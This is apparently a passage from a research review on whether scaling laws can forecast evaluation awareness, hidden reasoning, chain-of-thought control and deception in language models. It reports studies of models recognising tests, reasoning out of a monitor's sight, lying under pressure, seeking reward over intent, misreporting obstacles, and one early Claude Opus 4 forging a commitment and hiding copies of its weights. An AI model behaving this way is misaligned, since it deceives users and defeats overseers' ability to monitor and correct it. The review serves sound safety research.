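AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the probe separates the two kinds of prompt. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment prompt, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three test prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three deployment prompts score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the test prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. A probe with an AUROC of 0.2 separates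 the prompts as well as one with an AUROC of 0.8, but ranks them backwards. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore used the distance from 0.5, which cannot exceed 0.5.

They calculated this distance at every layer and kept the largest value for each model. This slightly favours large models, which have more layers and so more chances of a lucky result. If every probe were useless and the layers were independent, the largest distance with 400 prompts would be about 0.06 for a model with 18 layers and about 0.08 for one with 80. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true bias is probably smaller. It could not produce a large rise on its own, but it pushes the results towards the claimed law.

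### How many models support the law?

Chaudhary and colleagues report 15 models from four families, but they name only ten in those families: five sizes of Google's Gemma 3, two each of Microsoft's Phi-3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They also tested several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, but left them out of the main analysis. The 15 therefore probably include about five Qwen models that the scaling law does not describe.

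The ten remaining models are weak evidence for a law that holds across families. GPT-OSS contributes only one model, which cannot show a trend, and two models per family are too few to show whether a trend is smooth. Only Gemma 3 has enough sizes for that, and its largest model was an outlier in the layer-by-layer results. Llama 3.1 70B is the only model with more than 27 billion parameters, so the top of the curve depends on it alone.

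The researchers excluded Qwen because its results looked anomalous and because earlier work had reported contamination (test questions leaking into a model's training data). Contamination can justify dropping a model, but the earlier evidence of it came from mathematics benchmarks. The researchers had hypothesised that evaluation awareness increases with model size, and the appendix shows that it did not in the Qwen models. Excluding the only family that contradicted the hypothesis made the law look more general than the full data supported.

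GPT-OSS-20B scored substantially higher with the default chat template (the standard wrapper that marks who is speaking) than with the two others the researchers tried. A model's position on the curve therefore also depends on how the tester formats the prompts.

Chaudhary and colleagues do not report an exponent or the fit's error, so readers cannot use the published law to calculate a larger model's score. They also did not hold out the largest models to test whether a fit to the smaller ones predicted their scores. They describe a trend in models they had already tested and make no dated forecast.

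### The power law must break at some size

Even a well-measured power law could not continue indefinitely, because the score has a ceiling. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model has a distance from chance of 0.2 and a 70-billion-parameter model has a distance of 0.3. These invented figures imply

distance = 0.2 · (N / 7)^0.176

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The distance grows by half with each tenfold increase in size and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at about 1.3 trillion parameters. Beyond that, the formula predicts an AUROC above 1, which is impossible. An S-shaped curve through the same two points levels off instead:

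| Parameters | AUROC from the power law | AUROC from an S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 70 billion | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 700 billion | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1.3 trillion | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 7 trillion | 1.17 | 0.92 |

At 22 billion parameters, midway between the two points on a logarithmic scale, the curves differ by less than 0.01. No realistic test on 400 prompts could tell them apart there, so a good fit to small models would not show which curve to extend to larger ones. The difference matters for safety because, at 1.3 trillion parameters, the probe would separate every test prompt from every deployment prompt under one curve, while under the other it would still rank about one pair in nine wrongly.

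### Three families with three different patterns

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the probe method on 11 models from three families, with the same 203 pairs and 400 prompts. Six of the models were from Qwen 2.5, the family that Chaudhary and colleagues had excluded. Manek also asked each model whether each prompt came from an evaluation or deployment, which adds a behavioural measure to the internal one from the probes.

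| Model | Best probe AUROC | Position of best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) | Accuracy when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
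| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5% |

Probe scores in Qwen 2.5 rise, fall and partly recover as the models grow. In Gemma 2 they decline throughout, and a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters has the highest score. With 200 prompts of each kind, sampling error is about 0.05 in either direction, so Qwen's drop between 3 and 7 billion parameters is probably real, while the later recovery could be noise. The decline in Gemma 2 is much too large to be sampling error.

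Manek also checked whether contamination could explain these patterns. The first check gave each model the first 60 percent of a prompt to complete. A model that had memorised the prompts should have reproduced the missing text, but every model's overlap with it was low, between 0.114 and 0.158 on a scale where 1 is an exact match. The second check compared how well each model predicted the text of the test prompts and of similar prompts from elsewhere in the dataset. All 11 models predicted the test prompts less well, whereas contamination should have made them easier to predict. Models may still have learned about AI testing in general from their training text, which neither check would detect.

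These results refute the claim that evaluation awareness, measured this way, follows one power law in every family. Manek did not test Gemma 3 or Llama 3.1, so the trend reported for them may still hold. Qwen 2.5 is the only family in both studies, and both found that its awareness does not simply increase with size. Both also found the strongest signal in the 32-billion-parameter model at the second layer.

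Manek's workshop study is small, covering three sizes of Gemma 2, two of Llama 3.2 and no model above 32 billion parameters. The two studies may also score some layers differently. Chaudhary and colleagues count a probe that ranks prompts backwards as a strong signal, but Manek may simply take the maximum AUROC, which could miss such a probe. If that happened in the larger Gemma models, part of their decline would come from the scoring.

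The layer where the probes work best raises further doubt about what they detect. In both Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, it shifts from the late layers in smaller models towards the early layers in larger ones. Manek tentatively suggests that larger models may represent the context of a prompt more abstractly and make it available in earlier layers. But the first layers have done very little processing, so a probe that works best there may only be detecting the words in the prompt. A classifier trained only on the text of the prompts would be a useful baseline, but neither study included one.

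### A signal inside the model is not the same as behaviour

Across Manek's 11 models, there was effectively no correlation (about −0.09) between probe scores and how well models recognised tests when asked. If the probe measured an ability that models use, the two should rise together. The 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen models had the strongest internal signals in their family but answered no better than chance. Llama 3.2 1B had the strongest signal of all and also answered at chance, though it gave a usable answer to only 60 percent of the prompts.

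A probe detects information that a simple formula can extract from a model's activations, but the model may never use that information. A badly worded question can also hide an ability that the model has, and Manek used only one wording. A forecast of probe scores is therefore a forecast of something that may not affect what a model does, and the relationship between probe scores and behavior seems to differ by model family.

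The direct-answer results also show how performance on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset changes with model size. In Qwen 2.5, accuracy was above chance in all three models with at least 7 billion parameters, but it did not rise steadily. In Gemma 2, it fell from 77 percent to about 51 percent as size increased, so a forecast based on the Qwen results would have had the wrong direction. This part of the dataset has no dated forecast and no stable trend, although models of up to 32 billion parameters may be a poor guide to frontier models.

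Evidence from frontier models comes from what they write while they work. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, describes an OpenAI study of six models. In one test, the models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts, depending on the model. In real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, they did so in 4.6 to 23.5 percent. As a way to tell the test from real use, these statements would have an AUROC of 0.67 at the smallest gap the ranges allow (57 against 23.5 percent) and 0.90 at the largest (83.7 against 4.6 percent).

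Frontier models can therefore often tell that particular test from ordinary work. But the comparison covers only one test and one product, which differ in many ways besides one being a test. How often a model writes that it suspects a test also depends on both its ability to recognize tests and its tendency to mention them. If a later model stopped writing down its suspicions, its rate would fall even if its evaluation awareness stayed the same.

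The only forecast about frontier models comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay from November 2026. In it, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects evaluation awareness to increase further as OpenAI's pretraining loss enters a range of about 0.68 to 0.70. He gives neither a date nor an amount, so almost any increase would confirm the forecast.

### Reasoning without written steps

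Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains why models have needed written reasoning. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3) before it produces the next one. If a problem needs more processing than that, the model can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue. If a deceptive plan took 1,000 layers of processing, a model with 100 layers would have to write down unfinished parts of the plan about nine times, and a monitor could notice each time.

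Researchers can measure this ability by giving a model mathematics problems to solve without written working. They rate the difficulty of the problems it solves by how long a person would need, as in a time horizon, regardless of how long the model takes.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published results in December 2026 on how well AI models solve problems without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models the institute had tested earlier solved only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes at most.

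The increase from 6 to 40 minutes is nearly seven-fold, or about 2.7 doublings. A forecaster who assumed that the horizon doubles every year would have expected a 40-minute model about two years and nine months after the 6-minute one. A faster assumed rate would have given a better forecast, but no smooth trend through the earlier models would have predicted such a large jump from one new model.

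Both figures are estimates of difficulty, and they cover only mathematics. The result shows that a model no longer has to write out its working to solve hard problems. It does not show that the model does 40 minutes' worth of human thinking between two tokens, because a student may spend most of that time searching for an idea that the model recognises at once from its training. Nor does it show that a model could plan a deception for that long without writing anything.

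### Can pretraining loss predict it?

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues found that models reason better without written steps when the base model has lower perplexity (the exponential of pretraining loss). Some changes to the models' architecture also helped. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2026), draganover gathered further evidence of a strong correlation and urged other developers to follow OpenAI in publishing how their base models' perplexity relates to their horizons.

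This relationship could explain why the jump would have been hard to predict from a trend over time. Pachocki put the log-perplexity of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91, measured on OpenAI's own code. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it then changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, but mostly through later training and written reasoning. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was large. If lower loss improves reasoning without written steps, a trend fitted to the years when loss was flat would have greatly underestimated how fast that ability grew afterwards.

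Astra's architecture could also explain the jump from 6 to 40 minutes. Astra is a looped transformer, which means it sends its activations through some layers more than once before producing a token. In Astral Codex Ten's example, a four-layer model runs through its second and third layers three times, which gives it eight layers of processing. Looping therefore allows more steps between written tokens without adding layers. Pachocki has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so the change is moderate. But it came at the same time as the fall in loss, so we can't tell from the jump how much each contributed.

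Loss and reasoning without written steps may also both simply improve with time. thezvi raises this possibility about a related claim, that lower loss caused OpenAI's recent breakthroughs in mathematics, and asks how much of the correlation is due to everything always improving. The years when loss stayed flat help test this. If reasoning without written steps had improved just as fast in those years, the link to loss would be weak, whereas a pause and then a jump would support it. A fair test would also need models with the same architecture.

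In principle, a developer could now use this relationship to forecast its next model's horizon. It would predict the model's loss from the planned compute, estimate the horizon from the curve for earlier models, and publish both predictions before training. Most of the uncertainty would be in the curve from loss to horizon, since loss is easier to predict. Forecasting would be harder for outsiders, because losses from different developers are comparable only when measured on the same text with the same tokenizer. Microsoft made such a comparison with OpenAI's permission, and reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

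People knew little in advance about which abilities OpenAI's models would gain at which loss. The models began to produce major new results in mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and Pachocki writes that this was not at all clear beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, said that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear where on OpenAI's scale. The difference in log-perplexity between GPT-4 and the models that produced those results is about 0.15. The 0.1-nat tolerance that Snell and colleagues used is two-thirds of that difference, although losses on code and on web text are not directly comparable.

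For reasoning without written steps, researchers have described a trend after the fact and suggested a cause. Neither Wang and colleagues' summary of their findings nor Pachocki's essay gives a horizon that a future model should reach by a particular date. Wang and colleagues conclude that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring models as models scale, but this conclusion does not specify how much less useful.

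### Control over written reasoning

A model that needs written reasoning might still be able to control what it writes, and a deceptive model would need this ability to hide its plans. Researchers measure the ability by asking a model to change its reasoning in a specified way, such as leaving something out, and counting how often it complies.

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that frontier models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and called this good news for monitoring. In two families of open models, larger models had somewhat more control, but the effect tapered off at larger sizes. Control fell quickly with more post-training and with more compute at answering time. Anyone extrapolating from these early results would have expected heavily trained reasoning models to stay easy to monitor.

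The abilities that deception needs did not grow predictably. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives OpenAI's results for three successive models, on reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about its reasoning in 1.7 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9 percent. By November, Wang and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning and training data written by other models can increase models' control over their reasoning, although this kind of training had seemed to reduce it in March.

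Extrapolating from the scores themselves would have given a better warning, but only on a logit scale. A straight line through the first two percentages puts the third model, Astra, at 30.5 percent, half the 60.9 percent it reached. Converted to logits, the first two scores are −4.06 and −1.65. Another step of the same size leads to 0.76, or 68 percent, which is much closer.

This calculation was made in hindsight, and no dated forecast of this kind appeared before the results. It uses two data points and arbitrarily assumes that each new model is one equal step. It is also sensitive to the first score, which was very low. If GPT-5.5 Thinking had scored 1 percent, the calculation would have predicted 78 percent for Astra, and a score of 3 percent would have given 54 percent. But all three versions would have given developers reason to expect a large increase, at a time when the March findings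 suggested little reason to worry.

A high score still does not show that a model hides its reasoning on its own initiative. Инк, a Russian business publication, reports that in the OpenAI study, models with more control were not more successful in some tests of evading monitoring. The researchers therefore treat both control and reasoning without written steps as indirect signs of risk. Both show that a model is more able to conceal something, but not whether it has a reason to.

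### A warning that underestimated the speed

In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute warned about the combined effect of these abilities in *Loss of Oversight*, which described how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention. The institute then tracked the relevant properties as it tested new frontier models before release. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

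The May warning was right about the direction and came about seven months before the results, which makes it a better forecast than a trend described afterwards. It was based on an understanding of how models were changing, when a fitted curve would have had few data points. It fell short on speed, which determines how long developers have to find a replacement for reading a model's reasoning.

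## Does deceptive behaviour itself follow capability?

A forecast of the abilities that deception needs would show when models could deceive, but not how often they would. If deceptive behaviour rose or fell steadily with general capability, a capability index could predict how often models deceive. Researchers have tested for such a relationship by correlating behaviour scores with capability across models. Whether deception rises or falls with capability depends on the test, the task and the developer, and no known formula predicts its frequency in future models.

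### How to test for a link

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, wanted to know whether benchmarks that developers present as safety tests really measure capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used PC-1, which explained 70.8 percent of the variation, as the capability index. They then scored the same models on a safety benchmark, arranged so that higher meant safer, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, this is

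ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's rank on capability and its rank on safety, and n is the number of models. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on safety, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. A value of 1 means that the two orders match exactly, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.4 as low. MT-Bench, a conversation test that many developers use to measure alignment, had a correlation of 0.787 with the capability index and 0.798 with training compute, which by this standard makes it a capability benchmark.

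If a deception score behaved like MT-Bench, forecasters could treat deception much like any other downstream task. But even a perfect correlation with capability would not be enough to predict how often the next model will deceive, because Spearman's ρ depends only on the order of the models. It is the same whether deception rises from 1 to 2 percent across the sample or from 1 to 90 percent.

### Separating lies from mistakes

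A test that counts false statements tends to give more capable models better scores because they have more knowledge. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, scores first fell as models grew, because larger models had learned more of the misconceptions, and then rose again in still larger models. Both trends could occur without any change in the models' tendency to lie, so such scores can be a misleading measure of deception.

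*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes, made to get someone to accept it as true. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. The tester asks the model about the fact neutrally three times, adds two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no, and counts consistent answers as a belief. A separate prompt then gives the model a reason to say something false, such as a request to write a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass. The model has lied if its statement contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief contradicts the facts.

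Across 27 models from five families, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (correlation with compute of +0.873) and less honest (−0.599). If the models were independent, the 95 percent interval for the honesty correlation would run from roughly −0.80 to −0.28. Models from the same family share a lot of their training, so the true uncertainty is greater.

Part of this correlation may also come from how MASK scores honesty. The score is one minus the share of all examples on which the model lies, and a model cannot be counted as lying on an example where it has no consistent belief. Suppose two models each lie on half of the examples where they hold a belief. If the smaller model holds a belief on 50 percent of all examples and the larger on 90 percent, their honesty scores are 75 and 55 percent, although they are equally willing to lie. Comparing models only on examples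 where all of them hold a belief would remove this effect.

MASK is therefore good evidence that scale does not make models honest, but weaker evidence that it makes them dishonest. Among leading models of the time, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 percent for Grok 2. Ren and colleagues suggest that design decisions and fine-tuning probably explain the higher honesty scores.

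### Do more capable models scheme more?

The best-known claim that deceptive behaviour increases with capability comes from Apollo Research's June 2025 post *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*. Apollo gave models a goal in the prompt and put them in situations where covert action would serve it. It tested them with and without an emphatic instruction that nothing else mattered. In both settings, newer, more capable models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI schemed more often on average.

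Results varied a lot around the average, and in several cases a more capable model schemed significantly less than its predecessor on some tasks and significantly more on others. Apollo also saw a change in how models schemed. An early version of Claude Opus 4 forged a legal commitment, hid copies of what it took to be its own weights and wrote scripts to restore its preferred settings. The plan would probably have failed even in the toy environment, partly because the model had misconfigured the scheduler.

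Apollo meant the insistent prompt to isolate capability, expecting it to override the model's other inclinations, but later concluded that this had not worked. If one model schemes in 70 percent of attempts and another in 30 percent, the whole difference could come from propensity. Apollo regarded only one of its settings as a clean measure of propensity. In that setting, the model could underperform on a test without having any goal in its prompt.

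A research note listed on Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page reports that the organisation's tests of scheming precursors, the simpler abilities behind scheming, had limited power to predict its scheming results. Even a good forecast of those abilities may therefore not give a good forecast of deception.

### Models of similar capability behave differently

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was neutral, and the other added an inducement to deceive: pressure, a reward, weak checking or a conflict between goals. In a typical case, a tool reports that a file does not exist, and the test is whether the model claims to have downloaded it. Because the model was given the facts, a false report is unlikely to be an innocent mistake.

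Xu and colleagues then compared the deception rates with scores on capability benchmarks for similar work. In tasks that used tools, more capable models generally deceived less when induced. In coding tasks, they showed a weak tendency to deceive more. In long-running tasks, five of the nine models deceived in at least 94 percent of induced cases, which left little room for capability to make a difference.

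The rates for three developers show why pooling all the models can mislead:

| Model | Tasks with tools, induced | Coding, induced | Long-running tasks, induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 78.4% | 43.5% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 80.6% | 21.9% | 99.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 28.0% | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.0% | 64.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT 5.6-Terra | 45.5% | 27.3% | 84.7% |
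| GPT 5.6-Sol | 36.8% | 31.7% | 47.8% |

Deception in coding halves from DeepSeek's lighter model to its stronger one, but more than doubles from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Opus 5. The two Claude models differ in generation as well as size. A trend fitted to either developer's models would predict the wrong direction of change for the other's. Claude models also deceived more in coding than GPT models of about the same capability.

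The models' ranking also depends on the conditions. Grok 4.5 deceived in 3.1 percent of neutral long-running tasks, the second-lowest rate, and in 99.6 percent of induced ones, the highest. More inducement does not always increase deception. When Xu and colleagues added inducements one at a time for Claude Opus 5, deception fell from 58.7 percent with one inducement to 19.3 percent with four, while refusals rose from 24.2 to 57.0 percent. The model seems to have recognised the heavier manipulation as manipulation. The experiment covered only one model and one order of inducements, but it suggests that a simple curve may not fit deception rates well.

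Nine models are also very few for estimating a correlation, as Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found when they audited four agent-safety benchmarks in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. In their first seven models, scores for recognising harmless behaviour on one benchmark had a correlation of −0.64 with safety scores on another, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

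The four benchmarks do not test deception, but Wang and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer. They gave models 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or leak information. Among the first 21 models, capability had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding such behaviour, so more capable models tended to behave worse. The correlation was +0.07 among 19 models added later and −0.16 across all 40. The samples are too small to show that the relationship changed or to support a forecast.

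Within single developers, the correlation was positive for some and negative for others, and averaged −0.14. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, a model's developer accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in how models ranked on this test. Some of that could be due to chance because the groups are small, but it fits what Xu and colleagues saw.

The audit gives no evidence that a general safety index could replace these separate scores. The same 18 models ranked quite differently on the three benchmarks with enough data. A search for shared factors found none that passed the usual test, but Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from it because 18 models are too few to detect such a factor reliably.

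### How training changes the behaviour

Cross-family fits work for capabilities because developers all want higher scores and broadly agree on how to get them, but developers have no shared method for making models honest. A developer can train a model to admit failure, or accidentally reward it for hiding failure, without changing its mathematics score much. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes training GPT-5 to acknowledge its limits when a task is impossible, and reports meaningfully less deception than in earlier models, a change that a trend fitted to those models would have missed.

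Claude Opus 4 shows the same thing within one model. When the prompt only stated a goal or gave none, scheming roughly halved between the early version that Apollo tested and the released version. With the insistent prompt, it did not change significantly. General capability almost certainly did not halve between the two versions, so a forecast based on capability could have been right about at most one of them.

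Progress of this kind may not last, or may not cover every form of deception. GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, according to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model also showed more awareness of being evaluated, so similar scores may not mean similar behaviour in real use.

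Following one model through training avoids the differences between developers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this with several checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run on OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The study measured reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader (the process that scores the model's outputs) will reward. A reward-seeking model and a model that follows its developers' intent behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers had to create situations in which the two would behave differently.

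They did so by fine-tuning two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents stated that graders reward a certain behaviour and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. For the other copy they reversed the two preferences. The shorter account in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* defines the measure as

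grader gap = rate(grader wants it, leadership does not) − rate(leadership wants it, grader does not)

where each rate is how often that copy shows the behaviour. Using two copies matters because documents about, say, a style of programming might make a model use that style more often whoever is supposed to like it. The subtraction removes most of that effect.

In one test, a model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it could not finish the task without it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that graders reward finishing, and 9 percent if it had learned that they reward honesty, a gap of 78 points. For an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40 and 24 percent, a gap of 16 points. On 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader also tended to grow during training. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and a fictional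 EU regulation, stayed fairly flat, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models with a known disposition. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward. On one programming style, this version had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

This is some of the best evidence that a propensity related to deception can grow as training continues, but it doesn't establish a scaling law that forecasters could use. Capability and the amount of reinforcement learning both rise during a run, so we can't tell from the trend which of them matters, and safety training might change the result before release. The effect also may not occur in other models. In December 2026, vigji tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and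 after reinforcement learning, and did not find it (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

### The case for a scaling law of scheming

Apollo Research's *We Need a Science of Scheming* (January 2026) nevertheless argues that researchers should look for one, for three reasons. First, a developer may be unable to detect scheming after training, because a capable schemer would evade the tests. Second, researchers disagree widely about how likely advanced AI is to scheme, and they rely mostly on theoretical arguments. Third, a technique that removes scheming from today's models may fail on stronger ones, and nobody can judge whether it will without knowing what gets worse with scale.

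The argument that such a law exists rests on incentives in training. Reinforcement learning can only reward what looks good to the grader. On long tasks, hoarding resources or misrepresenting results can raise the reward. Oversight penalises only the misbehaviour it catches, so the rest survives. A model that understands it is in training can also behave well just to score well. Apollo is betting that if these pressures come from the structure of the training and not from details of the model's design, researchers can measure them now and extrapolate.

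Apollo offers two toy examples as illustrations, not predictions about real systems. In the first, larger models understand their graders better, so gaming the grader works in more kinds of training task, and success in one task makes the model more likely to try it in others. In the second, gaming is harder to learn than doing the task properly, but it transfers between tasks. With enough different tasks, even a small initial tendency to game the grader can become dominant.

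The mathematics of natural selection gives a way to make this precise. The Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population, has two terms:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

For reinforcement learning, z is how strongly an output shows a trait, w can stand for the output's reward, and bars denote averages. The selection term, on the left, describes how outputs with the trait become more or less common. The transmission term, on the right, describes how the trait changes within a given kind of output.

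Suppose that 20 percent of a model's answers include reasoning about the grader. Those answers succeed 60 percent of the time and the rest succeed 50 percent of the time, so the average is 52 percent. The covariance between reasoning about the grader and success is 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.52 = 0.016, and dividing by the average success rate of 0.52 gives 0.031. If training reweighted answers in proportion to their success, the share that reason about the grader would rise by that amount in one step, from 20 to about 23 percent. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but the example shows that a trait can spread because it is correlated with success, even if it doesn't cause it.

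*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this on a model's internal features as it learned to solve GSM8K problems. The researchers held each output's trait score fixed, which removed the transmission term, and trained for 20 steps. They tracked one feature that initially correlated with success, one that correlated with failure, and one neutral control. A feature's initial correlation with success was associated with the direction it moved, but features differed in how far they moved and by what path. The correlation can also change during training. A measurement at the start may therefore indicate which traits will grow, but it does not forecast how common they will become.

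In December 2026 Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al.), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common. The paper predicts that more varied training, at the same total compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model makes a million attempts, divided equally among its training environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets 100,000 attempts' worth of practice if there are ten environments, but only 1,000 if there are 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere gets a million in both cases.

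*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model in which reward-seeking starts out rare. However rare it is at first, it becomes dominant if the training environments are varied enough. In the toy model, the variety needed is roughly a power law in the initial frequency of reward-seeking, which is the form of scaling law Apollo hopes for. To use it on a real system, a developer would have to know how often the model reasons about reward before training, and how to count environments that partly resemble one another.

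These are conditional predictions about direction. For example, if training becomes more varied, reward-seeking should increase. A developer could test these predictions on small models. None of them gives a rate of deception for a named model or a date.

### Do the tests measure scheming?

A trend in scheming scores is worth extrapolating only if the scores measure scheming. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argue that both fields attributed human traits to their subjects too readily, relied on striking anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. An AI model that deceives after a prompt tells it to pursue a goal at all costs might only be following instructions.

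A test can be useful without measuring a model's tendency to scheme. Apollo treats a scheming rate above zero as proof that the model is capable of basic scheming reasoning, and a single clear case is enough for that. Such a result can support a warning about what models can do, but it can't establish a trend, because a trend needs rates that mean the same thing for every model.

Better controls make it harder to mistake an error or role-play for deception. MASK establishes what a model believes before calling a statement a lie. DecepEval compares each task meant to induce deception with a neutral version. Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders and measured the effect on behaviour, so their result does not depend on inferring intentions from a transcript. Even with these controls, fictional scenarios can differ from real work.

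Comparing failure rates across models can also mislead. Anthropic warns that the scenarios from its own search for failures often contain details tailored to the models it was testing at the time. Another model may fail less often only because nobody searched as hard for the version of the scenario that would make it fail. An old test can therefore make a newer model look safer than it is.

The scoring rule can also be at fault. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited, models label records of AI behaviour as safe or unsafe and are scored with a measure called F1. If a share π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2π / (1 + π). In R-Judge, 52.7 percent are unsafe, so this program would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models. A forecaster could therefore fit a curve closely to F1 scores and still learn little about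 how well models judge safety.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in an existing model

Researchers have had more success with the narrower problem of predicting how often an existing model will misbehave when many more people use it. Ordinary testing is of little help here. If a model passes all 1,000 tests it is given, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence), which would mean 3 million failures in a billion uses.

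Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that some queries are much more likely than others to produce a bad response. For each test query they estimate p, the probability that the model misbehaves, which may be far too small to show up in a few attempts. They then look at how the largest values of p grow as the number of queries increases. Extreme-value theory, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, suggests that the highest values follow a regular pattern. The method converts each probability to a score,

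ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and fits a straight line between ψ and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high. To forecast the worst of n queries, it extends the line to a share of 1/n.

Suppose that one test query in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two-thirds. If the line holds, the worst of 10,000 queries has a p of about 0.2 percent, the worst of 100,000 about 1.7 percent, and the worst of a million about 6.5 percent. A developer that had tested only 1,000 queries, and probably never seen the behaviour, would know to expect it after release.

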